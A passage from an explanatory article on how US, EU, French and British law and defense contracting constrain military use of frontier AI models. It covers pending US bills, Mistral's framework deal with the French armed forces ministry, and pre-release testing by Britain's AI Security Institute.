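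The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three bills, but each would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Hashim and colleagues describe these bills as regulating developers, not the Pentagon. The clearest attempt to limit the Pentagon is still the Senate committee's June defense bill, which would write a review of autonomous weapons into law. The House committee's version is weaker, so the chambers could easily drop the provision when they agree on a final text.

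Legislating limits on the military would be unusually efficient, because each new limit automatically narrows every contract with an "any lawful use" clause. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased data on Americans, Anthropic would regain most of its surveillance restriction without negotiating, and Google and xAI would have to follow the ban too.

### Britain and France

The American dispute would probably have taken a different form in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would therefore have no regulator to appeal to and would have to rely on its contract. It would also face no equivalent of the American designation.

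France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, that gives French forces and several defense research bodies access to its models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral has been willing to do defense work, so the ministry has had little need to coerce it. The ministry seems mainly concerned with having a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. The Fable episode made that concern look reasonable, since a US government order caused developers in India to lose access to the models involved overnight.

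Britain's Ministry of Defence depends on American companies. It contracted with Google for secure cloud services in 2025, and it has a large partnership with Palantir. There is no public case of the ministry making a frontier developer change its rules. Its bargaining position is weak because an American developer earns far more elsewhere and the US government can restrict what the developer exports.

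Britain has had more influence through testing than through military purchasing. Its AI Security Institute, which is part of the technology department, not the military, examines leading American models before release with the companies' permission. The companies cooperate partly because the institute's researchers are good at finding problems. The institute can't force a developer to fix anything, but it has a relationship with these companies that the defense ministry has not gained through its spending.
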